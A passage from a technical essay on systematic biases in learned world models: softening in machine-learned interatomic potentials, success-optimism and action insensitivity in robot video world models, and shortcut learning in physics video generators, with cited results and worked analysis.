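Molecular simulation supplies the case of thin sampling. Every arrangement of atoms has a potential energy, and the function that assigns this energy is the potential energy surface. It resembles a landscape. Stable arrangements sit at the bottom of valleys, and an atom that moves from one site to another must cross a pass between them. The height of the pass above the valley is the migration barrier. The force on an atom is the downhill slope,

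fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ,

where E is the energy and rᵢ the atom's position. A program that knows the forces can move every atom a tiny step, compute the new forces and repeat. This makes a molecular simulation a rollout of a world model without an agent.

Researchers usually compute the energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics that is too slow for large systems or long simulations. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a network used in place of DFT to predict the energy and forces from the atoms' elements and positions. So-called universal potentials cover most of the periodic table. The errors below are differences from DFT, which has errors of its own.

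Many universal potentials were trained on MPtrj, a set of about 1.58 million snapshots from the Materials Project database. Most of the snapshots come from relaxations, calculations that move the atoms of a crystal toward lower energy until the forces on them vanish. The snapshots therefore cluster near energy minima. Surfaces, defects and transition states between minima are rare in the set.

### Softening and its correction

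In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested three early universal potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, on the kinds of structure this sampling underrepresents.

| Quantity | Cases | Predictions compared with DFT |
|---|---|---|
| Surface energy | 147 surfaces | too low, with a few exceptions |
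| Highest vibration frequency | 229 compounds | too low in over 90% |
| Barrier for a magnesium ion | 470 paths | mostly too low, with average errors of 0.30 to 0.49 eV |
| Forces in high-energy states | 1,000 compounds | slope below 1 in over 90% |

A surface that curves too gently would produce all of these errors. Near the bottom of a valley, the energy is about ½kx², where x is the displacement and k the stiffness. The restoring force is then kx, and the vibration frequency is proportional to √k. If a model underestimates k by 20 per cent, its forces and energies at a given displacement are also 20 per cent too low, and its frequencies are about 11 per cent too low. Deng and colleagues call this softening and attribute it to the training data, where most energies and forces are small.

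The last row of the table shows the broadest test. For each compound, the researchers ran a simulation at 1,000 kelvin, took ten disturbed states from it and fitted a straight line to the predicted forces as a function of the DFT forces. A slope below 1 means that the predictions for large forces are too small.

Such a slope alone does not prove a correctable error. The ideal weather forecast in the previous section's Gaussian example also had a slope of 0.8 against the outcomes, only because part of each outcome was unpredictable. Dividing that forecast by 0.8 would raise its mean squared error from 3.2 to 4.0 squared degrees. To tell the cases apart, one can rescale the predictions and check whether they improve.

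CHGNet tends to underestimate forces, which is called softening. This error was predictable, because a correction fitted to one arrangement of atoms also reduced the error on others. Deng and colleagues multiplied the model's energy by a single constant, which scales all its forces equally, and fitted the constant to one high-energy arrangement of a lithium compound. On other arrangements of that compound, the slope of predicted against reference forces rose from 0.859 to 0.965, and the average force error fell from 0.190 to 0.166 eV per ångström. When they instead adjusted all the network's weights using ten arrangements, the error fell to 0.125.

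However, the researchers estimate that removing the common scale error would cut the average force error across the 1,000 compounds by only about 15 per cent. The correction was in the right direction for nine compounds out of ten, but most of the error was specific to particular atoms and arrangements, so a single constant could not correct it.

Rescaling cannot correct a curvature with the wrong sign, because multiplying by a positive number leaves the sign unchanged. *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) examined directions along which a potential predicts negative curvature, meaning that the crystal should spontaneously distort. DFT gave positive curvature, and hence a stable crystal, for 42 of 53 such directions with MACE, 57 of 65 with CHGNet and 53 of 60 with M3GNet. Users can therefore treat a predicted instability as probably false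 before running DFT, at least for crystals like those in the study, whereas the force slope gives them no such rule. Agreement among the three models does not confirm an instability, because they can share the same false one.

Knowing where the training data is sparse also helps locate errors. *UniFFBench* (2025), which compares universal potentials with laboratory measurements, found that the potentials are more accurate for pairs of atoms that occur more often in the training data.

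Materials data sets contain hardly any pairs of atoms that are much too close together, and *Improving Reliability of Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials with Physics-Informed Pretraining* (Zheng and Fung, 2026) shows networks predicting unphysical energies at separations below 1 ångström. The direction of the error can be predicted from physics. The repulsion between atoms grows without limit as they approach, so a network whose predictions level off must eventually predict too little energy. *MLIP Arena* (2025) found that many models with top scores on ordinary crystals perform poorly on isolated pairs of atoms, and that several could not sustain simulations as the pressure rose to 500 gigapascals. Zheng and Fung improved both accuracy and stability by first training the networks on a simple physical formula that includes the repulsion. This gave the networks information about these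 short distances without any new quantum calculations.

### Whether barriers are still too low

Later data sets deliberately include higher-energy arrangements of atoms. *Are Universal Potentials Ready for Alkali-Ion Battery Kinetics?* (Guo, Gui and Wang, 2026) describes one of them, Open Materials 2024 (OMat24), which has about 118 million structures made by disturbing relaxed crystals. These came from displacing atoms at random, running short simulations at 1,000 and 3,000 kelvin, and recording how displaced crystals relaxed.

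Guo and colleagues tested many potentials on 44 cases of lithium or sodium migration in battery materials. Models trained only on MPtrj consistently underestimated the migration barriers. MACE's average error was 312 meV after training on MPtrj and 148 meV after sAlex's 10.4 million structures were added. A version trained on OMat24 had an error of 89 meV, within the usual uncertainty of DFT itself. The largest drop came with sAlex, whose structures come from relaxations rather than deliberately disturbed crystals, so the number and variety of crystals evidently matter, as well as how high on the energy surface they lie. Network design also matters, since the Orb-v3 models reached errors of 75 to 111 meV without OMat24 and gained little or nothing from adding it.

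These errors have large practical effects because the rate at which ions move depends exponentially on the barrier. Bheemaguli, Xiao and Sai Gautam (2025), in *Evaluation of Foundational Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials for Migration Barrier Predictions*, note that a change of 60 meV alters the rate tenfold at room temperature. At that temperature, an underestimate of 300 meV therefore makes ions about 100,000 times too mobile. The early models in Guo's study overestimated mobility in simulations at 800 and 1,200 kelvin, as expected when barriers are too low.

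Bheemaguli and colleagues compared five potentials with published DFT barriers for 574 migration paths. By their counts, the sign of the error depends on the potential.

| Model | Training data | Barriers too low |
|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | MPtrj up to early 2021 | 78% |
| CHGNet | MPtrj | 73% |
| MACE-MP-0 | MPtrj | 52% |
| SevenNet | MPtrj, sAlex, OMat24 | 43% |
| Orb-v3 | MPtrj, Alexandria, OMat24 | 42% |

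MACE-MP-0 learned from the same data as CHGNet but shows almost no bias in either direction, so the gap in the data doesn't by itself determine whether a model overestimates or underestimates. Bheemaguli and colleagues describe SevenNet and Orb-v3 as balanced too, but each overestimated about 330 of the 574 barriers. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely and the paths were independent, the expected number would be 287, with a standard deviation of 12. The paths aren't fully independent, but the newest models in this comparison may well be slightly biased in the opposite direction, toward overestimation.

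MACE consistently underestimated barriers in Guo's tests but not in these, and part of the reason may be the reference values. Guo and colleagues matched important DFT settings to those of the Materials Project, while Bheemaguli and colleagues took barriers from the literature. When the reference values and the training data use different settings, an apparent overestimate can be a disagreement between two DFT calculations. *Atoms that Matter* (2026) describes such a difference in a set of lithium barriers. The reference calculations omit a correction that the models' training data include for certain metals. Those metals are involved in 1,035 of the 1,656 usable hops, so the study reports these hops separately.

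In *Migration as a Probe*, Cao and Clancy (2025) report errors with the opposite sign to the one expected. They studied a chromium atom moving through antimony telluride, for which DFT gives a barrier of 0.34 eV. MACE-MP-0, used as supplied, overestimated the barrier by about 0.7 eV. A MACE network that they trained from scratch on about 20,000 arrangements of this material overestimated it by more than 4 eV. Cao and Clancy describe the supplied model's surface as "softened", but softening should lower a barrier, and this model's barrier was too high.

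The test method may have contributed. The researchers computed energies along the path that DFT had found. A model's own best path between the same endpoints can't have a higher barrier than the one it predicts along DFT's path, and might have a lower one. But Deng and colleagues also used predefined paths and found barriers too low, so the method alone is unlikely to explain an error twice the size of the barrier. The network trained from scratch is more direct evidence of what can go wrong, since its data also clustered near equilibrium and it extrapolated steeply upwards. When a network has few high-energy examples, its energy surface is poorly determined in that region, and may be too low or too high depending on the network's design and the rest of its training.

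Averaged over many materials, the early models predict barriers that are too low, and a counterexample from one material does not refute this. But the sign of the error cannot be predicted for a single barrier or for an arbitrary universal potential. Even with M3GNet, more than one barrier in five was not too low in the larger test. *Bridging Atomistic and Mesoscale Lithium Transport* (2025) also found errors of both signs, of up to 15 per cent, when it applied a pretrained MACE model to two lithium–silicon compounds. Users therefore have to measure the sign again for each new model.

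To correct the supplied model, Cao and Clancy trained it further on about 1,000 arrangements from simulations at 600 kelvin. Its error on the barrier fell to 0.16 eV, but it then considerably underestimated the energy needed to slide one layer of the material over another, which the untuned model had predicted best. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes softening as a bias that training on a few high-energy structures can remove. That holds for motions similar to those in the added structures, but other motions need to be tested separately.

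### The symmetry explanation

Nong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials*, dispute that near-equilibrium data cause the low energies. They used nine potentials to predict the energy above the hull, which is how far a crystal's energy lies above that of the most stable combination of competing materials. They tested more than 150,000 crystals from the Materials Project, over 90 per cent of which were in MPtrj. The errors were small when the models evaluated crystals as DFT had relaxed them. When the models relaxed the same crystals on their own energy surfaces, the energies came out too low and the average error roughly doubled for most models. For the best model, it rose from 12 to 27 meV per atom.

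The increase was concentrated in crystals with low symmetry. Nong and colleagues scored each crystal from 1 to 9 by adding the number of free dimensions of its repeating cell to the average freedom of its atomic sites, so a higher score means lower symmetry. For the best model, relaxation raised the error from 12 to 41 meV per atom in crystals that scored at least 5, but only from 11 to 14 in the rest. The researchers suspect that the networks don't handle crystal symmetry properly.

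Relaxation itself offers a simpler explanation. Suppose a crystal's true energy is ½kx², with its minimum at x = 0, and a model has the right energy there but a small error ε in the force. The model's energy is then ½kx² − εx. Relaxation moves the atom to x = ε/k, where the model's energy is −ε²/2k, which is below the true minimum whatever the sign of ε. Each free coordinate adds another such term, so the predicted energy falls further below the true minimum in less symmetric crystals, which have more free coordinates. Searching for the lowest predicted energy can therefore produce the bias even without a gap in the data or any special difficulty with symmetry. Softening would increase the bias because it lowers k, which is in the denominator.

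The strongest evidence that broader data don't remove the effect comes from Nong and colleagues' tests of two versions of the network eSEN. Relaxation raised the error from 13 to 33 meV per atom in the version trained only on MPtrj, and from 13 to 57 meV per atom in the version also trained on OMat24 and Alexandria. But some of the second version's errors were positive and others negative, and the researchers found that about half of the final structures in OMat24 had not fully relaxed. The result counts against near-equilibrium sampling as the only cause of low energies. It doesn't contradict Deng and colleagues' finding about forces in disturbed crystals, which is a different measurement.

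### Pressure errors that more data did not reduce

In *Dyna-Mat*, Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues (2026) tested 15 potentials against 17 DFT simulations of metals, alloys, perovskites, layered compounds and molecular crystals at 293 to 1,500 kelvin. They grouped the potentials by training data, from the oldest generation to the newest. The table gives each group's median error. The pressure figures exclude the molecular crystals.

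| Training data | Force error (eV/Å) | Pressure error (GPa) |
|---|---|---|
| MPtrj | 0.166 | 0.82 |
| MPtrj and Alexandria | 0.106 | 1.04 |
| Larger and more varied sets, mostly including OMat24 | 0.063 | 0.82 |
| Several sets with different DFT settings | 0.054 | 3.40 |

Over three generations of models, force errors fell by two thirds, but average pressure error did not fall. The jump in the bottom row comes mainly from Meta's UMA models, which failed badly on one platinum-cobalt alloy. Another model in the same group, MACE-MH-1-OMAT, had the lowest pressure error of all. The newest group also did best on a measure of how well the predicted and reference pressures overlapped, which limits the influence of a single extreme failure. So the newest models are not generally worse at pressure.

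The cause may lie in the training labels rather than the choice of structures. Pressure depends on how the energy changes when the whole crystal expands or contracts, and calculating it requires more precise DFT settings than calculating forces does. Gawkowski and colleagues suspect that the settings used for the large data sets were precise enough for energies and forces but not for pressure. Cao and Clancy, who saw a persistent pressure offset in their untuned model, attributed it to a gap in the data, because the model had been trained on crystals at their zero-temperature volumes. If that were the main cause, the hot structures in OMat24 should have reduced the pressure error along with the force error, but the median pressure error did not change. If the labels are at fault, adding structures computed with the same settings would repeat the error, however well those structures covered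 the energy surface.

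## Robot world models that expect success

Recordings of robots contain few failed actions, because people usually record a robot to teach it a task and keep mainly the attempts that worked. A world model trained on such recordings may show a cup rising with the gripper even though the gripper missed it. If errors like this always favoured success, engineers could predict their direction and correct for them.

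### Testing a policy inside a video model

Testing a policy on a real robot is slow, since someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. A video model that takes actions as input can replace the robot in these tests. The policy receives a photograph of the starting scene and an instruction, and outputs a short series of arm movements. The model uses the photograph and the movements to generate what the robot's cameras should record next. The policy then chooses its next movements based on the generated images, and the process repeats. A person or a second AI model judges whether the finished video shows success, and the share of videos judged successful is the policy's predicted success rate. *Ctrl-World* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a widely used model of this kind, generates three camera views about one second at a time.

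A planner can also use this kind of video model to choose actions. False predictions of success do more harm in planning, because the search favours actions that the model predicts will succeed.

### How a model can learn to ignore the action

Suppose that every recording of a gripper above a cup continues with a good grasp. The starting image then predicts the outcome by itself. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, put this formally. Let f(x, a) predict success from a starting situation x and an action a, and suppose that the data contain only one action, π(x), for each situation. Define

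h(x) = f(x, π(x)).

The predictor h ignores the action, but it matches f on every training example and so has the same loss. Similarly, the network that used the label instead of the block's weight could do so without increasing its training loss.

A predictor that ignores the action can't achieve a low loss on a pair of examples in which one action succeeds and another fails from the same start. It must assign both actions the same probability p of success, so its combined logarithmic loss is −ln p − ln(1 − p), which is at least 2 ln 2. A predictor that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero.

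The argument shows only that a network can ignore the action. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a model that was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations but still generated realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target. Some robot data sets also include failures. DROID, on which Guo and colleagues trained Ctrl-World, has about 19,000 failed attempts among its 95,599 recordings.

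### Failures confirmed by execution

To test a model on failures, Xu and colleagues started from successful demonstrations in LIBERO, a simulator of tabletop tasks. They kept the start of each one and altered the rest in one of six ways: the arm overshot its approach, shook on contact, gripped too weakly, let the object slip, released it early or tilted its wrist. They then ran every altered sequence to see whether it still succeeded. In the LIBERO-Goal group of tasks, 1,196 of the 1,680 test sequences succeeded and 484 failed.

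The main model in the study was Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images and a value, a number that estimates eventual success. The released version hardly responded to the change of action. Its average value was 0.601 for the failures and 0.603 for the successful demonstrations from which they came. It gave a value above 0.5 to 79 per cent of the failures, which alone would suggest a strong expectation of success, but to only 69.5 per cent of the altered sequences that succeeded.

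On LIBERO-10, a group of longer tasks, the same model had the opposite bias. It gave a value above 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of failures and 0.3 per cent of successes. This may be because the training targets shrink by 1 per cent for each remaining step, so even a certain success has a value below 0.5 when it is 69 or more steps away. The model was equally insensitive to actions in both groups of tasks.

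### What retraining changed

Xu and colleagues expanded the 2,000 original training records with 242 of these confirmed failures and 580 altered sequences that had succeeded. They did not change the network's design or loss function. In a separate, shorter comparison, they used either 140 altered failures or 140 failures that the policy had produced on its own, with the same successful examples in both cases. The table shows results for the 484 test failures.

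| Training data | Failures with a value above 0.5 | Mean value, failures | Mean value, successful originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, long training | 79.5% | 0.602 | 0.605 |
| Altered sequences added, long training | 30.2% | 0.300 | 0.582 |
| Original data, short training | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 |
| Policy's own failures added, short training | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 |
| Altered failures added, short training | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 |

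Training on the altered sequences lowered the values the model gave to failures far more than those it gave to successes. Training on the policy's own failures lowered both by similar amounts, so the model became less optimistic but learned little about which actions fail. This is consistent with the argument about pairs, although the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing. Three further long training runs did worse than the first, with 38 to 43 per cent of failures still valued above 0.5.

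Retraining also made the model somewhat too pessimistic. The share of successful altered sequences with a value of 0.5 or less rose from 31 to 38 per cent, and for tilted wrists it rose from 35 to 68 per cent. With 0.5 as the cutoff, the model classified about 64 per cent of all the test sequences correctly, up from 55 per cent before retraining but below the 71 per cent it would have scored by always predicting success. When the researchers labelled every altered sequence a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded, the model became much more pessimistic, and the average value of successful actions in the training set fell to 0.147.

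The generated video improved less than the values. The researchers scored the video by checking whether a compressed version of the predicted images was closer to the recorded success or to the recorded failure. On 231 of the test failures, the share closer to success fell from 56 to 45 per cent, while the share with a value above 0.5 fell from 73 to 28 per cent. Anyone judging policies by the video would therefore still see many false successes.

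Retraining had a larger effect on Ctrl-World's videos of a real robot arm moving a cup. After further training on successes alone, the model produced videos closer to success for 27 of 30 failing sequences, compared with 10 of 30 when the training included altered sequences. Three human raters watched videos for 15 of the failures and judged that the model had shown success in 8 cases before the retraining and in none afterwards. The automatic measure counted 13 and 6, so it overstated the optimism but showed the same direction of change. Retraining on the cup did not help with a second task, picking up a cube.

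Better predictions did not improve control. In LIBERO, Cosmos Policy's average task success rate was 96.8 per cent with the original data and 96.6 per cent with the altered sequences. In RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator, using the predicted values to choose among candidate actions brought no clear benefit.

### How common the optimism is

The six kinds of alteration came from *MiraBench*, an earlier benchmark by Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026). They define optimism bias as the probability that a model's video shows success when the true outcome is failure. Optimism bias ranged from 12.8 to 87.2 per cent across 12 versions of robot and general video models.

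Further training on mostly successful demonstrations raised the optimism of the smaller version of DreamDojo, a robot world model, from 51 to 77 per cent. The share of ordinary tasks it completed also rose, from 14 to 92 per cent. The larger version made a similar gain on ordinary tasks, but its optimism stayed at 87 per cent.

These percentages depend on the assumption that the altered actions would fail. When Xu and colleagues executed action sequences with the same kinds of alteration in LIBERO, fewer than half failed, even at the greatest severity. That rate may not apply to MiraBench, which uses different robots and tasks, but some of the predictions that MiraBench counts as optimistic could be correct.

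Oddly, before the extra training, the larger DreamDojo completed only 18 per cent of ordinary tasks, yet the benchmark counted 87 per cent of its videos of failing actions as successes. The two tests used different judges and partly different robots, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the optimism score partly measures whether the video changes when the action does. If so, the score partly reflects the same insensitivity to actions that Xu and colleagues found.

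### Where the overestimate is largest

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, measured how false successes affect the scores of whole policies. They ran four policies on three two-armed tasks in the simulator RoboTwin 2.0, with ordinary and randomised surface textures and ten attempts in each combination. They then gave the recorded actions to Ctrl-World and to their own model, DreamTrue, and people who did not know which model had made each video judged the results. For Ctrl-World, the line that best fitted the 24 predicted success rates was

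p = 0.919s + 0.087,

where s is the true rate and p the predicted one. The overestimate is 8.7 percentage points for a policy that never succeeds and only 0.6 points for one that always does.

Some of this pattern would appear even in a model with no preference for success. Let a be the share of true failures that the model shows as successes, and b the share of true successes that it shows as failures. Then

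p − s = a(1 − s) − bs.

A world model can overestimate a policy that always fails but can't underestimate it, and the reverse is true of a policy that always succeeds. Ctrl-World predicted success for 26 of 144 real failures (18 per cent) and failure for 13 of 96 real successes (14 per cent). The difference between these rates is about one standard error. Ctrl-World produced twice as many false successes as false failures partly because there were more real failures than real successes.

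Subtracting a constant from Ctrl-World's scores would not remove the error. The scores were 5.4 points too high on average, and subtracting 5.4 from each would leave the fitted line 3.3 points too high for the worst policies and 4.8 points too low for the best. The mean absolute error was 12.9 points, and the subtraction could not bring it below 7.5.

DreamTrue had 12 false successes and 11 false failures, with an average bias of 0.4 points. It had fewer false successes than Ctrl-World and no more false failures. Li and colleagues had trained it on altered actions without executing them. They rewarded it for videos in which a second model, trained on human labels, found no visible defects, such as an object rising after a missed grasp. But DreamTrue and Ctrl-World also differ in design and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the altered actions.

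### World models that underestimate success

Several studies found errors in the opposite direction. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) trained a video model partly on attempts by a policy called OpenVLA. They then used the video model to score OpenVLA and versions of it with random noise added to the actions. The first row below shows the average of their results for four groups of LIBERO tasks.

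| Policy | Success rate in the simulator | Success rate in the video model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| With noise of 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| With noise of 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| With noise of 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The model underestimated the familiar policy and overestimated the unfamiliar ones. No correction based on the predicted score alone could fix both errors, because it would have to raise a score of 0.42 to 0.67 and lower a score of 0.50 to 0.09. Quevedo and colleagues report that the model ranked the noisy policies correctly. When the original policy is included, however, the model scored the least noisy version highest, though by less than the standard error.

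World models can also underestimate success, even in unfamiliar scenes. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind used a video model to rank eight policies accurately, but the predicted success rates were too low. They were also too low for the team's best policy in scenes with new objects or backgrounds. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), Ctrl-World tended to underestimate policies, whereas Li and colleagues found that it overestimated them. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks too easy, but that comparison had only five real attempts per task and policy.

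Faulty physics in the generated video is one likely source of underestimates. Quevedo and colleagues saw an orange disappear during a rollout, and a judge would count that as a failure even if the policy was good. A world model can therefore make some errors that favour success and others that favour failure, and the balance varies with the policy and the task.

Engineers can still measure that balance for one policy, but they need new real trials for each new policy. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) pairs a small number of real trials with simulated ones and uses the differences to correct a much larger set of simulated results.

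### Correct rankings and wrong reasons

Many engineers only need to know which policy is better, and they can sometimes learn this from a biased model. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a model designed to capture failures predicted the success rates of six policies, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates. But engineers also need to know why a policy fails if they want to improve it.

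In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven world models. They ran five policies on 20 RoboTwin tasks, with 50 attempts at each task in the simulator and matching attempts in the world models. Experts labelled the stage at which each failed attempt went wrong. For each task, the researchers correlated the policies' success rates in each world model with those in the simulator, and did the same for how often each policy failed at each stage. DW05 had the highest average correlation for success, at 0.597, but averaged only 0.052 for the stage of failure. Chance variation between attempts can't explain these low figures, because a second run of the simulator correlated with the first at 0.942 for success and 0.903 for the stage of failure.

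One task required a robot to arrange blocks by size. In the simulator, a policy called FastWAM failed while grasping the small block in 66 per cent of attempts and while placing it in 16 per cent. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6 and 46 per cent. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would therefore work on placing the block, even though the policy failed more often at grasping it in the simulator.

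Ctrl-World's correlation for success was 0.173 on WorldFailBench, compared with 0.860 in Li and colleagues' test. WorldFailBench compares policies within each task, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't raise the correlation. It also lets each policy react to the generated images, whereas Li and colleagues replayed recorded actions. A high correlation from replayed actions or pooled tasks may therefore not hold for a policy that acts inside the model.

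WorldFailBench also examined 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes in which a policy's success rate differed sharply from one scene to the other. The world models understated the difference in 95 per cent of comparisons. The researchers had chosen the pairs because success changed there in the simulator, so a model that placed the same change a few centimetres away would also count as understating it. The models also often got the direction of the change wrong. In one pair, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

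## Video models that learn shortcuts instead of physical laws

A shortcut is a rule that predicts well on the training data but is not the law that generated the data. A robot model uses a shortcut if it predicts success whatever the action, and a block model does if it relies on a label instead of the hidden weight. As with the robot model, if the shortcut and the law agree on every training case, the training loss is the same for both. On a new case, the model's error is the difference between their predictions, which anyone who knows both rules can calculate in advance. The law for falling and colliding balls is in textbooks, so the hard part is finding the shortcut.

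The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current video generators capture regularities that correlate with physics, such as objects generally falling downward, but do not enforce physical laws.

### Copying the nearest training case

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators from scratch on simulated clips of coloured balls. Each clip showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding elastically, or a thrown ball falling. The generators received the first three frames of a clip, which are enough to work out the speeds, and produced the rest. The researchers measured the balls' velocities in the generated frames and compared them with the simulator's.

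For constant motion, a large model trained on 3 million clips had an average error of 0.012 on speeds and sizes within the training range, close to the measurement error of 0.010. Outside that range, its error was 0.427. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model's error there was 0.433 after training on 30,000 clips, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

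In further tests, the models' errors tended to shift speeds towards those seen in training. A model trained on speeds of 2.5 to 4.0 made slower balls move too fast, much as the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted pressures closer to those they had seen. Another model, trained only on speeds near 1 and near 4, tended to speed up or slow down balls at speeds in between to match one of the two groups. When the researchers narrowed the gap, the model handled most of the missing speeds correctly.

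Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example. Their most striking evidence is that, after they added mirror images to the training clips, a slow ball moving right sometimes turned round and moved left. But the reversed clip is not the closest in velocity. A ball moving right at 1.0 differs in velocity by 1.5 from the slowest training ball moving right, and by 3.5 from the slowest moving left. Something else in the frames must have affected the match. Someone who knew the training set could have predicted that slow balls would speed up, but not which of them would reverse.

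The predictions are much more specific when two features always occur together in training. In one experiment, all balls were red and all squares were blue, so the clips were equally consistent with objects keeping their shape and with red objects always being balls. In all 1,400 tests, the model turned a red square into a ball, or a blue ball into a square, immediately after the frames it was given. In all 202 tests that set colour against size, the object kept its colour and changed size. Six such pairings gave a consistent order, with colour preserved best, followed by size, speed and then shape.

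Someone who knows this order and the training pairs can predict what the model's incorrect video will show. But the order came from the same tests it summarises, and models trained on other data may not follow it.

New combinations of familiar objects caused fewer errors. The researchers built scenes from a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 combinations, and kept ten for testing. People judged 67 per cent of the model's videos of the test combinations physically abnormal when it had trained on six combinations, 18 per cent after 30 and 10 per cent after 60. The number of training clips also rose, from 0.6 million to 6 million. But the model trained on six combinations produced only 3 per cent abnormal videos for new scenes of those same six, so the variety of combinations probably mattered more than the number of clips. Model size mattered too, since a smaller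 model trained on all 60 combinations still produced 24 per cent abnormal videos in the test.

Information lost in the frames could cause some errors even without a shortcut. When the widths of a ball and a gap differed by about a pixel or less, the frames did not show whether the ball would fit through, so a model that had learned the exact laws would face the same problem.

### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

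Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict well also learns the underlying law. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions around a sun. It predicted positions in unseen solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

To find out what the network had learned, they examined how it generalised from a little new data. The procedure, which they call an inductive bias probe, starts by inventing a quantity that depends only on the true state. The researchers fine-tune the network on a few examples of that quantity, record its predictions for other inputs, and repeat this with many invented quantities. A network that has learned the state should treat two inputs alike when their states match. In a world with finitely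 many states and yes-or-no answers, the probe measures

R = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)) and D = P(m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)),

where φ(x) is the true state behind input x and m is the fine-tuned network. A low R means that the network splits one state into several, and a low D means that it merges different states. For orbits, where states vary continuously, the researchers used 100 invented quantities and compared the network with a model that had access to the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The orbit network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

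They also fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which by Newton's law is F = Gm₁m₂/r². A program then searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the program used predictions from the model with access to the true state, it found Newton's law every time.

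Lost information may explain part of this failure. A light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the positions contain little information about it, whereas the comparison model received the mass directly. But missing masses do not explain why three of the five formulas omit distance, which can be calculated from the positions. The formulas are weak evidence, because a search program returns one even when the predictions follow no simple rule. From this experiment, an observer can expect the force predictions to be wrong but cannot say in which direction.

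Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move in the board game Othello from the list of earlier moves, then fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. Many of the wrong boards they produced allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The networks tended to merge boards when the training task created little need to distinguish them, so someone who knows the task can list the boards that a network is likely to confuse.

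### Scores on current tests

These experiments used small networks and artificial worlds, whereas Physics-IQ tests commercial and open video generators on real footage. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. A model is given the opening of each video and generates the next five seconds, which are scored on how closely their movement matches the recording. A score of 100 means the generated video differs from the recording only as much as two real takes differ from each other. The best model scored 29.5, and a model's score was unrelated to how realistic its videos looked.

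Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found unclear or wrong instructions for 69 of the 198 test videos and irrelevant movement in 59. They corrected these faults and revised the scoring rule, which changed the ranking considerably. Grok Imagine Video then scored 34.8, HunyuanVideo-1.5 33.4, Wan 2.2 32.2, Cosmos3-Nano 29.1, Sora 2 26.5 and P-Video 25.3.

Sora 2's results show that the score depends on much besides physics. With the original instructions, it scored 40.6 in a single run from October 2025 but averaged 15.7 in April 2026. Better instructions raised the April average to 26.5, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. A moving camera lowers the score because the video no longer matches the fixed-camera recording, even if every object moves correctly.

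*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests video models without using reference recordings. Each of its 40 tasks has a starting image, an instruction and a relation that software can measure, for example that the distance an object falls grows with the square of the time. Eight models generated 1,280 videos. Up to 15 of the 100 points are for continuity and a visible event, and the rest are for correct physics.

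| Model | All tasks | Free fall | Equal-mass collision | Light reflection | Linked water vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 57.8 | 29.5 | 25.4 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| MiniMax-H3 | 54.9 | 25.8 | 26.1 | 49.8 | 98.2 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 42.5 | 34.5 | 14.5 | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 37.8 | 24.3 | 17.1 | 95.8 | 99.0 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.7 | 22.7 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 93.1 |
| LingBot-Video | 32.3 | 34.4 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 97.4 |
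| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 32.0 | 23.6 | 11.3 | 24.7 | 95.4 |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 18.8 | 18.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 94.1 |

The average free-fall score of 26.6 overstates how well the videos follow physics. Every free-fall video passed the continuity check, which contributes 12 to 15 points, so the average implies a physics score of only about 14 to 17 out of 100. Correct synthetic videos scored 97.5 on average, so the measuring software does not explain the low scores. The software's ordering of videos matched a human rater's in 52 per cent of comparisons, close to the 57 per cent agreement between people.

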